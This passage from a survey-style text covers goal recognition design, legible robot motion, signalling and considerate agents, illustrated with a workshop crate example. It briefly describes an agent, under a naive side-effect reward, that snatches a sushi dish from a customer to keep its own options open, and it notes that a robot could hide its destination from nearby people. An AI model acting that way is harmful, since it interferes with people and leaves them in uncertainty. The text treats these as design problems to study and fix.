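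That figure of 0 holds only if nobody turns around. A passenger could step left, step back and then walk the shortest way to either gate, wasting two steps. The paper's formal definition allows such a plan, so by that definition the WCD with three barriers is 2, and no arrangement of ordinary two-way barriers can make it lower. In the open hall, a budget of two steps is enough to raise the WCD from 4 to 6. The paper's introduction uses that budget, but another passage wrongly gives the minimum as four.

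The 2019 version adds gentler changes than removing an action. The builder can put conditions on an action, for instance by making passengers for one gate collect a key from the corner on their side first. The builder can also add a sensor or improve one. In another example, a robot arm rearranges blocks behind a screen. The observer hears the arm moving but not which block it moves, so the observer can only count actions, and the WCD is 3. A sensor on one block lowers it to 1. If the arm's gripper can also widen but not narrow as it works, the arm has to move the narrower blocks first, and the observer can tell from the first action which arrangement it is building.

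Barriers can't shorten the ambiguity in the crate example. Both benches lie beyond the corridor, so a barrier there would cut off both, and a barrier past the junction would take effect only after the goal was clear. The builder would have to add a route. If a new aisle led from the entrance to bench B in five steps, and a barrier closed the right turn at the junction, each bench would still be five steps away and the first step would reveal the goal. The 2014 search can't find this design because it never opens a route.

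All of these changes happen before the other agent starts acting. *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) extends the idea to changes that the observer makes while that agent is acting.

### How much redesign achieves

In the 2014 tests, the search had 30 minutes per problem. It finished 63 to 95 percent of the problems, depending on the domain, but found improvements in only 47 percent in one grid domain, 21 percent in the other, 14 percent for package delivery and 9 percent for stacking blocks into words. The average reduction was about 3.4 actions in the first three domains and 1 in the last, presumably counting only the problems that improved. In one grid problem, closing a single passage lowered the WCD from 4 to 0.

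The 2019 tests allowed up to four changes and again required that no goal become harder to reach. The table gives results for an observer that sees every action. The last two columns are for agents that follow optimal plans.

| Domain | Average WCD, no wasted steps | Average WCD, up to three wasted steps | Average reduction through redesign | Problems improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 12.1 | 1.29 | 82% |
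| IPC-Grid+ (a second grid domain) | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.57 | 50% |
| Stacking blocks into words | 7.0 | 10.1 | 0.52 | 61% |
| Campus | 1.2 | 5.3 | 1.01 | 50% |
| Depots | 1.2 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Intrusion detection | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0 | 0% |

In every row, allowing three wasted steps adds more to the WCD than redesign removes, so the assumption about how people behave matters more here than the choice of barriers. For depots, a builder who assumes optimal plans would expect about one ambiguous action, but could face eight or nine if people stray slightly. The comparison is rough because the reductions come from a separate set of runs that may have covered fewer problems. The table leaves out package delivery, for which the paper reports an average WCD of 0 and an average reduction of 1.78, figures that can't both be true of the same problems.

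When the observer missed some actions, sensors lowered the WCD more than barriers did. For intrusion detection, removing or reordering actions did not lower it at all, but placing sensors lowered it in 71 percent of problems, by 1.73 on average from a starting value of 3.5. Computing the WCD took between 0.3 and 4.2 seconds on average when the observer saw every action, but 160 seconds for the block problems with noisy sensors.

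Each of these times is for computing one WCD, and a search may need hundreds of such computations. To avoid repeating them, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, trained a neural network to predict WCD from a grid's layout, using 150,000 random grids whose WCD they had computed. Their method uses the network to find the change to the layout that would lower the predicted WCD fastest, makes that change, and repeats. A penalty for each change limits the total number of changes. The method can open blocked cells as well as block open ones.

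On 6-by-6 grids, the method lowered the WCD about as much as an exhaustive search and took 0.2 seconds instead of 2. On 13-by-13 grids, the exhaustive search and the 2014 search each needed more than an hour for a single grid. The new method still worked on these larger grids and lowered the WCD more than a greedy search that picks the best single change at each step.

Kasumba and colleagues also tested whether redesign works on people, which they believe nobody had done before. They first paid 200 online workers to play 15 short games each, moving from a start to a goal on a 6-by-6 grid. A model that assumed workers take the shortest route predicted 71 percent of the moves of workers it had not been fitted to, while a neural network trained on other workers' moves predicted 84 percent.

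For the second experiment, they prepared four versions of each of 30 new grids: the original, one produced by the greedy search, and two produced by their own method, one assuming shortest routes and the other using the network trained on people. Another 200 workers each played one version of all 30 grids, with a goal assigned at random. They measured how many opening moves two workers with different goals shared. The version based on human behavior had the least overlap overall, and it also made goals easiest to infer from the first part of a walk.

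The overlap result is the stronger of the two because it directly compares what people did. The inference test relied on the same model of human behavior that had shaped the winning grids, which may have favored them. The changes were also drastic, with up to 20 allowed on a grid of 36 cells. The method limits the number of changes but doesn't require every goal to stay as close as before, so some of the added clarity may have required longer walks.

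The 2024 method also defines WCD differently. It predicts one path per goal and counts the opening moves those paths share, while the 2014 definition considers every optimal path. In the open airport hall, a model that predicts everyone will sidestep first would give a WCD of 0, although a passenger can walk four steps ahead without revealing their goal. The 2024 number is closer to typical behavior but doesn't bound the worst case.

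### Using the bound to decide whether to wait

The WCD gives an upper limit on how long a considerate agent must wait for the other agent's goal to become clear. If people take the shortest way, the robot never has to guess as long as it can hold its crate while the person takes four steps. If people may waste two steps, it has to be able to wait for six. If the robot has to act sooner, the builder knows in advance that it will sometimes act without knowing the goal, and can plan for that.

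The limit is often too cautious. In the workshop, a walk stays ambiguous for five steps only if the person changes direction at exactly the wrong place. A robot that always allowed for this would hold the crate longer than necessary on most days. Since the WCD doesn't account for how often each walk happens, it can't be used to judge whether the extra waiting is worthwhile. The expected-case measure helps with that, though a rare walk that stays ambiguous for a very long time can have little effect on the average.

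The WCD also counts ambiguous steps without measuring how much harm a wrong guess could do. If the crate were so low that people could step over it, a wrong guess would barely inconvenience the person, but the WCD would still be 3. Conversely, a chemical robot may have a WCD of 1 and still ruin an experiment by acting during that one step.

The WCD also counts ambiguity that doesn't affect the agent's decision. Suppose there is a tool rack one step beyond bench A. Someone going to the rack walks past the bench, so the two goals share five steps and the WCD rises from 3 to 5. But the robot only needs to know which passage to keep free, and the left turn on the fourth step shows that. Because the WCD is a maximum over pairs of goals, a builder can fix this by leaving out every pair that calls for the same response from the robot, which brings the result back to 3 here.

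### What redesign costs the people in it

The rule only prevents the shortest route to each goal from getting longer. In the open airport hall, a passenger has 15 shortest routes to each gate. One barrier leaves 5 of them, and the row of three barriers leaves only one, along the walls. Passengers who want to avoid a crowd, or who need a wider path for a wheelchair, may be worse off even though the number of steps is the same.

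The rule also covers only the goals on the builder's list. Suppose nobody listed a café two steps straight ahead of the entrance. One barrier makes the walk to it four steps, and three barriers make it six, but the search would treat both designs as adding nothing to passengers' walks. This is the problem of the unlisted goal again, except that correcting the list later, which is enough for a recognizer, leaves the barriers in the way until someone removes them.

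The designers have partly answered such objections. They prefer the smallest set of changes that achieves the lowest WCD, and a builder can cap the number of changes. They offer conditions and sensors as alternatives where a barrier would be too restrictive. A builder could also add the café to the list of goals, and the search would then reject any barrier that lengthens the walk to it. None of this helps with goals nobody foresaw, so it seems wise to watch how people use a space for a while before closing any part of it.

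Earlier recognition also reduces the privacy of people who would prefer to keep their goals to themselves. Sensors don't restrict anyone's movement, but they let the observer learn more. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who benefits. Keren and colleagues describe one application in the home of someone with a disability, where the system should notice early that the person is approaching a hot oven. In the airport, officials track passengers for security, and the passengers may gain little from it.

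Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of people raise privacy concerns and could be used for unethical surveillance. They say their work doesn't directly facilitate such misuse, although others could exploit the wider field. The first claim is hard to reconcile with their second experiment, which they designed to make people's goals easier to infer from their movements.

A more interesting reply in the 2019 paper is that people who want privacy can use the same tools to find the route that keeps their destination ambiguous for longest. This works in the open hall, where a passenger can walk four steps ahead without lengthening the trip. But once a redesign reduces the WCD for optimal plans to 0, every shortest route reveals the goal on the first step, and anyone who wants to keep it private has to walk further. Few passengers could compute the most ambiguous route in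 any case.

A considerate agent can reduce this drawback by learning less. The robot in the workshop needs to know whether the person will use the left or the right passage, and a sensor at the junction that reports only the direction of the turn would be enough. The sensor does not need to record whether the person then stopped at the bench or went on to the tool rack.

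## Behavior that makes its own goal easy to read

Goal recognition design shortens the ambiguous stretch by changing the environment. An agent can also shorten it by choosing a route that makes its goal clear early. The person and the robot in the workshop can each do this for the other, since the person also has to guess where the crate is going.

### Expected motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, but they write more carefully when somebody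 else has to read a note.

Suppose two bottles stand side by side and a robot reaches for the one on the right. Most people would expect a straight reach, but for much of the way, a straight reach could be aimed at either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can rule out the left bottle early, although someone who knew the goal would not have expected the swing. The expected motion is also legible, meaning it makes the goal easy to read, when only one goal could explain it. Expected and legible motion conflict when several goals fit, which is the situation the considerate agent faces.

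### Scoring a route

Dragan and Srinivasa measure legibility by the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement with more weight on the early part. For a route made of separate steps, the score is

legibility = Σ wₜ · P(true goal | first t steps) / Σ wₜ

where wₜ is the weight of step t. An observer who is certain of the true goal from the first step onward gives a score of 1. The probability is the same posterior as before, based on excess cost. Predictability has a simpler score, exp(−cost), so the cheapest movement is the most predictable.

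The person has no choice of route in the corridor, so this example replaces the workshop with an open grid. Both benches are three steps forward, with A two steps to the left and B two steps to the right, so each is still five steps away. With the same priors, β = 1 and weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the robot's probability for A changes as follows when the person is going to A.

| Step | Weight | Forward first | Left first |
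|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Legibility** | | **0.75** | **0.98** |

One step left makes the route to bench B two steps longer than the shortest route, and a second makes it four steps longer. Walking forward afterwards doesn't change this, so the left-first route scores (5 × 0.945 + 10 × 0.992) / 15, or about 0.98. Walking forward first leaves the probability at 0.7 for the first three steps, which have most of the weight.

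Both routes take five steps, so turning early doesn't make the trip longer. Turning early helps even more when the person is going to B, because the robot initially expects A. A person going to B scores 0.41 if they walk forward first and 0.89 if they step right first.

The WCD of the open floor is 3, the same as in the corridor, because a person can still walk three steps forward without revealing their goal. But a cooperative person there can reveal it on the first step. In the corridor, even the most helpful person going to A scores only 0.75. A builder who expects cooperation can therefore plan for much less ambiguity than the worst case, but only where the environment has a route that reveals the goal early.

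Clarity takes less extra walking on the grid than it would on a real floor, where people can walk diagonally. A straight walk to A is about 3.6 steps, while going left and then forward takes 5. If the formula uses straight-line distances and is applied at five evenly spaced points on each route, the direct walk scores about 0.89 and the left-first walk about 0.93. Few people would walk 1.4 extra steps for a gain of about 0.04.

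### The first experiments

To test whether people read motion as the scores predict, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Slowed-down videos showed a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Each character had one video of a direct reach and one of an exaggerated reach. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched both videos, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched their expectation. Others watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

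The exaggerated reach made the goal easier to identify. On a scale that combined speed and accuracy, the exaggerated reach averaged 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the direct reach and 2.5 for random guessing. The direct reach matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in the answers.

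The difference in expectations was clear for the dot. The paper also claims a difference for the human, but the reported p-value, 0.28, doesn't support it and may be a misprint. For HERB, participants found the exaggerated reach at least as expected as the direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five other people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

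The scores were based on the assumption that everyone expects the same efficient reach, so a robot that plans for one imagined observer may be harder to read than its score indicates. The videos also left out the human's head, so viewers couldn't use gaze direction. In a workshop, a glance toward a bench could reveal a person's goal before they take a step.

### When exaggeration backfires

The legibility score can reward exaggeration without limit. For a point moving toward one of two goals, Dragan and Srinivasa prove that bending the path further away from the wrong goal always raises the score in their model, so an optimizer can produce wider and wider arcs. (In the grid example the benefit stops after two steps left, because each further step adds as much to the trip to A as to the trip to B.)

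As the arc widens, real observers stop comparing the two goals and may decide that the robot is broken or is doing something else entirely. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how inefficient the motion can be and calls the permitted range a trust region. In user studies with novices, legibility rose within this region, but outside it people became confused and less confident that they knew what the robot intended. A builder has to find the limit by testing with people, because the score keeps rising after they stop understanding.

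Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe a measure that could detect this problem. They add "behaving at random" to the explanations the observer might consider, and penalize the agent for making that explanation likely. They treat this as a separate objective called explicability, but a builder could combine the penalty with the legibility score. Without an addition like this, the legibility score can't reflect that the observer has stopped believing in any of the listed goals.

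Exaggeration can also point to a different goal. Suppose a sink is four steps to the left of the start. Two steps left then fit a trip to the sink as well as a trip to bench A. A person who doesn't know that the robot is also considering the sink may step left to be helpful and leave the robot unsure. Dragan and Srinivasa describe the same limit for three objects in a row. The most legible way to reach the middle one is to go straight for it, because leaning to either side suggests the object on that side.

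### Legible plans

In longer tasks, an agent can reveal its goal in other ways, such as by taking the most informative action first. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the same goal. It models the probability an observer would assign to each possible goal after each action. It then scores each plan by averaging the legibility of all the plan's openings and subtracting a penalty for length, and selects the plan with the highest score.

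The tests covered nine planning domains, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones in six of the domains, when the observer sees every action. A legibility of 1.58 means the chosen plan scored 1.58 times as high as the shortest plan.

| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Plan length, no length penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Plan length, small penalty |
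|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid navigation | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Package delivery | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |

Plans that were 10 percent longer were noticeably clearer on the campus, but plans that were 35 percent longer were barely clearer in grid navigation. The very long plans for blocks and packages came from loops of actions that raised the score with each repetition, similar to the ever wider arcs of a reaching hand. The tests involved no human observers, and a person watching a robot repeatedly stack and unstack the same block would probably think it was broken.

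The benefit also depends on what the observer sees. When the simulated observer missed 80 percent of the action details, the legibility gain for package delivery fell from 3.08 to 1.15, but the plans were still 44 percent longer than necessary. Lepers and colleagues consider agents that are visible only part of the time, which may do better to choose a route where the observer can see them. In the workshop with a camera over the left passage only, someone going to B could wave at the camera before turning right.

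An agent also has to take the observer's map into account. In one example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map that doesn't show the obstacles. The robot takes a route that would be easy to interpret on the commander's map, even though this means crossing obstacles. If the robot is wrong about what that map contains, it may cross the obstacles and still confuse the commander.

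### When the observed person signals on purpose

A person who knows that a helper is watching may choose an action partly for what the helper will learn from it. Researchers call this behavior pedagogic, and call a helper pragmatic if it interprets actions as deliberate signals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) work out when a single signal is enough to reveal a goal.

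One example is a block-building task. A person and a robot have built a tower of two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The finished shape can be X, which has both new blocks at the side, or Y, which has one at the side and one on top, added in either order. Suppose the robot initially gives X a probability of 20 percent, and the person, who wants X, puts a block at the side.

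A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone building X would always put the block at the side, while someone building Y would do so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for X, seeing the block at the side raises it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. For a starting probability b, the result is 2b/(1 + b), and assuming that people are more rational can't raise it further.

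Since Y still looks more likely, the literal robot puts its block on top and completes Y. The person couldn't have prevented this, because starting with a block on top would also have led the robot to complete Y. The same thing happens whenever the starting probability of X is below one third.

A pragmatic robot also considers what the person could have done instead. A person who wanted Y would have put the first block on top, since that would have made the goal clear even to a literal robot. The robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means X, and adds its own block at the side. Someone building Y loses nothing by starting on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal that the person loses nothing by giving, one round of such reasoning gives the best result the pair could achieve. The open grid has such signals, left for A and right for B,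 but the corridor has none before the junction.

A pragmatic robot can do worse than a literal one if people don't signal. Someone who wants Y and isn't thinking about the robot puts the first block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds X. If nobody signals and one person in five wants X, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of the time. The literal robot always builds Y, so it is wrong only 20 percent of the time. In this example, the pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of the people who want Y signal deliberately.

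Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this objection, but reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The argument is good for a robot that works with the same people every day, because someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to signal, while a literal robot gives anyone who wants X no way to get it. The argument is weaker for a visitor who meets the robot once.

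The pragmatic robot's certainty also requires people to choose almost perfectly. In the same example, with the robot model's noise constant set to 1, the probability of X after a block at the side is 31 percent if the person's β is 1, 71 percent if it is 5, and 95 percent if it is 10. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their method by calculating such probabilities and didn't test it with people.

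The person bears most of the burden of pedagogic behavior. Even when a signal adds no steps, they have to think about how the robot will interpret it, and they give up some privacy. In return they get better help or a clear passage. If signaling adds 1.4 steps, as on the real floor, it must lower the chance of a 6-step detour by at least 23 percentage points to be worth it for them. A considerate agent should therefore not rely on people to signal unless signaling is easy.

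### When the considerate agent shows its own intentions

The person in the corridor also doesn't know the robot's goal, which could be to take the crate to a passage or to the far spot. If the robot turns toward the far spot early, the person can keep walking without hesitating. Turning early may require the robot to move more, but it benefits the people nearby, so an agent with a caring coefficient above zero has a reason to do it.

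A robot that is plainly heading for the passage to B will still block it. Showing its intention helps only if the person can respond, for instance by taking another route before reaching the junction or by telling the robot to stop.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion seemed to improve performance, fluency, trust and comfort when people and a robot worked together on a physical task. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility* cites a related 2015 study in which participants preferred legible motion to both predictable motion and motion that only avoided obstacles.

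Legibility can conflict with other kinds of consideration. Dragan and Srinivasa found that a legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, if that is the best way to distinguish two goals. When the obstacle is a person, the added clarity does not justify passing closer. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that gives legibility its own weight and also considers distance from the person, visibility, smoothness and deviation from the normal path. The planner observes the person for one second, predicts the rest of their movement and plans around it. In simulation, it had the highest legibility scores when the person stood still or reached for a distant object. The study did not ask people whether they found the motion clear, and the builder still has to choose the weights.

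A robot may not need to be equally legible all the time. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose motion can be set from −1 (ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model starts with a random path and gradually removes noise to produce a path that fits the chosen setting. A second turns that path into robot actions. At the highest setting, the system roughly matched an earlier method that produces only highly legible motion, and it reached the right block every time.

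Shi and colleagues describe the middle setting, 0, as the most predictable. But they assign the settings by ranking sample paths from least to most legible, which doesn't ensure that the middle path is the most efficient. The system estimates the observer's belief from the robot's position alone, and they tested it only in simulation. The same control that lets a robot save effort in an empty room would also let it hide its destination when people are nearby, leaving them to deal with the uncertainty.

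Legible motion might also help people catch a robot's mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm placing colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm toward the right hole at any time. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in either 25 or 75 percent of the 64 trials, and its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading. Each of the six conditions had ten participants.

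Legibility had no significant effect on how well people judged whether the robot needed correcting. The robot's reliability mattered more. People failed to correct 11 percent of the unreliable robot's mistakes and 3 percent of the reliable robot's. They also interfered with 10 percent of the reliable robot's successful attempts, compared with 2 percent of the unreliable robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and step in at the first sign of trouble.

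The study was probably too small to rule out a modest benefit from legible motion, and its task was poorly suited to showing one. People stepped in when only 4 to 16 percent of the path remained on average, whether the motion was predictable or legible, and by then the destination was usually obvious. In half of the planned failures, the robot was going to miss the holes and put the shape down near the right one, so motion that clearly pointed there could have looked correct.

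Legible motion had one possible drawback. When people corrected the unreliable robot, greater physical effort was less closely associated with a precise correction if the motion was legible than if it was predictable. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider predictable motion for a robot that often fails. The evidence is thin, but it is a reason for builders to check how often a robot reaches its intended goal before they make that goal more obvious.

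## Protecting every goal that still fits

Clear signals and a better layout can shorten the ambiguous period, but they can't always remove it. In the corridor, the robot may have to put its crate down while both benches are still possible goals. It can hedge by carrying the crate to the far spot. Researchers usually build hedging into an agent by changing its reward so that it gives up some of its own reward to keep other people's goals achievable.

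### Adding other people's goals to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider an agent that finishes its task before anyone else acts, like a student who cooks in a shared kitchen and then leaves. It affects the others only through the state it leaves behind. On every step the agent receives α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is the reward for its own task. On the last step it also receives a term for the others:

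last reward = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

F(s′) measures how good the final state s′ is for the others, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are caring coefficients. When α₁ = 1, α₂ is the single coefficient described earlier.

To compute F, the agent needs a list of value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given state onward, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. F has three versions:

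- Expected return: F = Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- Worst case: F = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0
- Losses only: F = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

Expected return rewards the agent for helping and penalizes it for harm. The worst-case version uses only the value function with the lowest value, however improbable, to guard against rare disasters. The losses-only version gives no credit for helping, because it counts any value above the starting value as equal to the starting value.

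These versions can lead to different behavior. In one grid, six agents take turns playing with a doll, each entering from a different place. With α₂ = 10 and expected return, the first agent leaves the doll near most of the others. With the worst case, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any agent must make is as short as possible. With losses only, it puts the doll back where it found it, because any other place would be worse for agent 6.

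*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment. It defines negative side effects by their impact on other agents' ability to act, and uses a cost-minimizing planner to find plans with few of them.

### What more caring buys

Craft-World is a Minecraft-inspired grid in which agents collect wood and a hammer and make a box in a factory. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. In the first experiment, one agent makes its box and leaves, and then a second agent tries to do the same. When α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make a box. When α₂ is small but positive, the first agent returns the key with little or no loss to itself.

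With a larger coefficient, the first agent also carries extra wood to the factory and loses 12 points in addition to the points it loses for its steps. It then loses more than the second agent gains, so their average reward falls.

Another experiment puts both agents in the grid at the same time, which is closer to the crate example. On every step, the considerate agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the other agent's expected reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report these results:

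| α₂ | Behavior of the considerate agent | Its reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. If the considerate agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough. If it lets the other agent go first, it loses 8 points and saves the other agent 8, so the coefficient must be above 1, and the combined total stays the same. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a very small amount of caring, although the size of the gap depends on the 100-point penalty the designers chose for an agent that never gets the key.

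In a set of kitchen tasks, the outcome also depended on whose abilities the value functions described. In one task, the next cook had a peanut allergy. A considerate agent spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen, while an agent that imagined itself as the next cook spent one step cleaning it, which left the other cook unable to work. In another task, a tall agent that imagined itself returning put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. Likewise, the robot in the workshop should judge a detour by how much it would hinder the person who has to take it, who may be pushing a heavy cart.

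In both Craft-World experiments and in the kitchen, the considerate agent knew the other agent's goal. The results are good evidence that the coefficient works as intended, but little evidence about how the agent acts when that goal is ambiguous.

### Using goal probabilities as weights

A list of value functions can describe several people, or several possible goals of one person. A robot watching one person can give each goal that still fits the person's behavior its own value function and use the goal's posterior probability as P(V). The table shows what happens if the robot puts the crate down when the person is at the junction, two steps from either bench. Each step counts as −1, without discounting.

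| Place for the crate | Robot's extra steps | Person's steps to A | Person's steps to B | Expected return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage to A | 0 | 8 | 2 | −6.2 | −8 |
| Passage to B | 0 | 2 | 8 | −3.8 | −8 |
| Far spot | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

For the passage to B, the expected return is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−8) = −3.8, which is 1.8 lower than for the far spot. Using the far spot takes the robot 2 extra steps, so if it decides by expected return, it goes there only when α₂ is above about 1.1. If it decides by the worst case, the difference in return is 6, and an α₂ above one third is enough.

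The weights change as the person moves. After one step toward A, the probability of B is about 5.5 percent, so blocking B now adds only 0.33 steps to the person's path on average. Under expected return, the robot would need an α₂ of about 6 to carry the crate to the far spot.

An agent can also ignore the length of the walk and check only whether each goal is still achievable. In this version, F is the total probability of the tasks that someone could still begin from the final state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it with an agent that has to put away the key to a mail room. Five other agents are equally likely to need the key next, but some can't enter every room where the first agent could leave it.

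With α₂ = 1, the agent left the key in the nearest place, which only 40 percent of the others could reach. With α₂ = 5, it chose a place that 80 percent could reach, and with α₂ = 25, it walked to a distant place that everyone could reach. The coefficient limits how much farther the agent will walk to include more of the others. At 25, it will take up to 5 extra steps to include the last 20 percent.

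This version suits goals that an action could make impossible. It would not help the person in the corridor, because they could still reach bench B with a crate in the way, and this version does not count the 6 extra steps.

### Where the weights go wrong

All of these formulas depend on accurate goal probabilities. If the robot wrongly gives A a probability of 99 percent, blocking B barely lowers the expected return. A goal that isn't on the list gets no weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to obtain a realistic distribution, and that a wrong one could lead the agent to do harm while its designers believe it is being considerate.

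Planning for the worst case is less sensitive to wrong probabilities because it ignores their size. But a noisy model of behavior never rules a goal out, so the robot protects B as strongly after the other agent takes one step toward A as it did at the junction. It would walk to the far spot even if the probability of B were one in a million. A cutoff can remove such unlikely goals, but then what the robot does depends on the cutoff chosen.

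Considering only the worst case can also hide a harm the robot could easily prevent. Suppose the list includes a storeroom 40 steps away, on a route the crate can't block. The lowest value is then −40 wherever the crate goes, so the robot rates the far spot and the passage to B equally, and puts the crate in the passage. A builder can avoid this by subtracting from each value the value the person would have had if the robot had done nothing. The storeroom then has a loss of 0, and a blocked bench has a loss of 6.

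Expected return has a different weakness, which is that help for one goal can offset harm to another. Suppose a cart in the passage to A adds 3 steps to that route, and the robot can clear the cart away while it puts the crate in the passage to B. Clearing A saves 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 steps on average, and blocking B adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The expected return is therefore slightly higher than if the robot left everything alone, even though someone going to B has to walk 6 extra steps.

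Whether that is acceptable depends on who walks there. If the same person makes all the trips and goes to A seven days out of ten, they gain a little over time and might agree to the arrangement. If someone else makes the three walks in ten to B, that person loses out for the other's convenience. The losses-only rule would prevent this trade because it gives no credit for clearing A. But the cap applies to each value function separately, so if one value function adds up the interests of two people, a gain for one can still cancel a loss for the other.

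### Goals that no single action can protect

Hedging works in the crate example because the far spot leaves both benches clear. If the far spot is full and the crate has to go in one of the passages, no placement protects both goals. Expected return is higher for blocking the passage to B, which adds 1.8 steps for the person on average, compared with 4.2 for the passage to A. The worst-case return is −8 for both passages, so it gives no reason to block the passage to the less likely bench instead of the other. A builder who uses the worst case therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, and expected return is a natural choice.

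With only one person in the corridor, the two goals conflict only in the robot's calculations, because the person has just one of them. If two people are walking, one to each bench, the robot is certain to delay one of them, and watching longer won't prevent that. The formulas are the same for both cases unless the builder separates them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do this by giving each person their own caring coefficient and list of possible value functions.

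They illustrate it with three agents who each want to cross a grid. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1 walks through the garden if it gives agent 2 no weight, and walks around it if it gives agent 2 a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, agent 1 gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everyone out, so agent 3 has to take the longer path too, even though agent 1 gives agent 3 the same weight as before.

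Other ways of combining people's interests may be fairer. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest looking only at the person who would be worst off, giving more weight to people with lower expected returns, or letting the members of a group vote on a shared value function. All of these still require comparing one person's loss with another's. If one person rates a detour at −6 and another rates it at −600, the second rating will dominate under most of these rules, and it is hard to know whether the gap reflects a real difference in loss or just a different scale.

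### Preserving the ability to do later tasks

Some methods protect a wide range of goals without information about what anyone wants. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for staying able to do other tasks after its current one. They treat every possible state of the environment as the goal of an equally likely future task, and compute how quickly the agent could reach each one from its present state. An agent that breaks a vase loses reward because it can no longer do any task that needs the vase.

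The simplest form of this reward can lead an agent to interfere with people. In a grid that represents a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a customer who will eat it. The agent takes the dish off the belt because it couldn't do any task involving the sushi once the customer had eaten it. Similarly, a robot that values access to bench B might stop a colleague from parking a cart in the passage, even if the colleague has a good reason.

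To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state with the state that would have resulted from a baseline, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only up to the value it would have had under the baseline. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. In tests with exact calculations, the agent stopped interfering with the sushi and caused no side effects in three other grids. A neural network approximation was less reliable, causing 0.12 to 1.04 side effects per run, depending on the grid.

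### Choosing what to compare against

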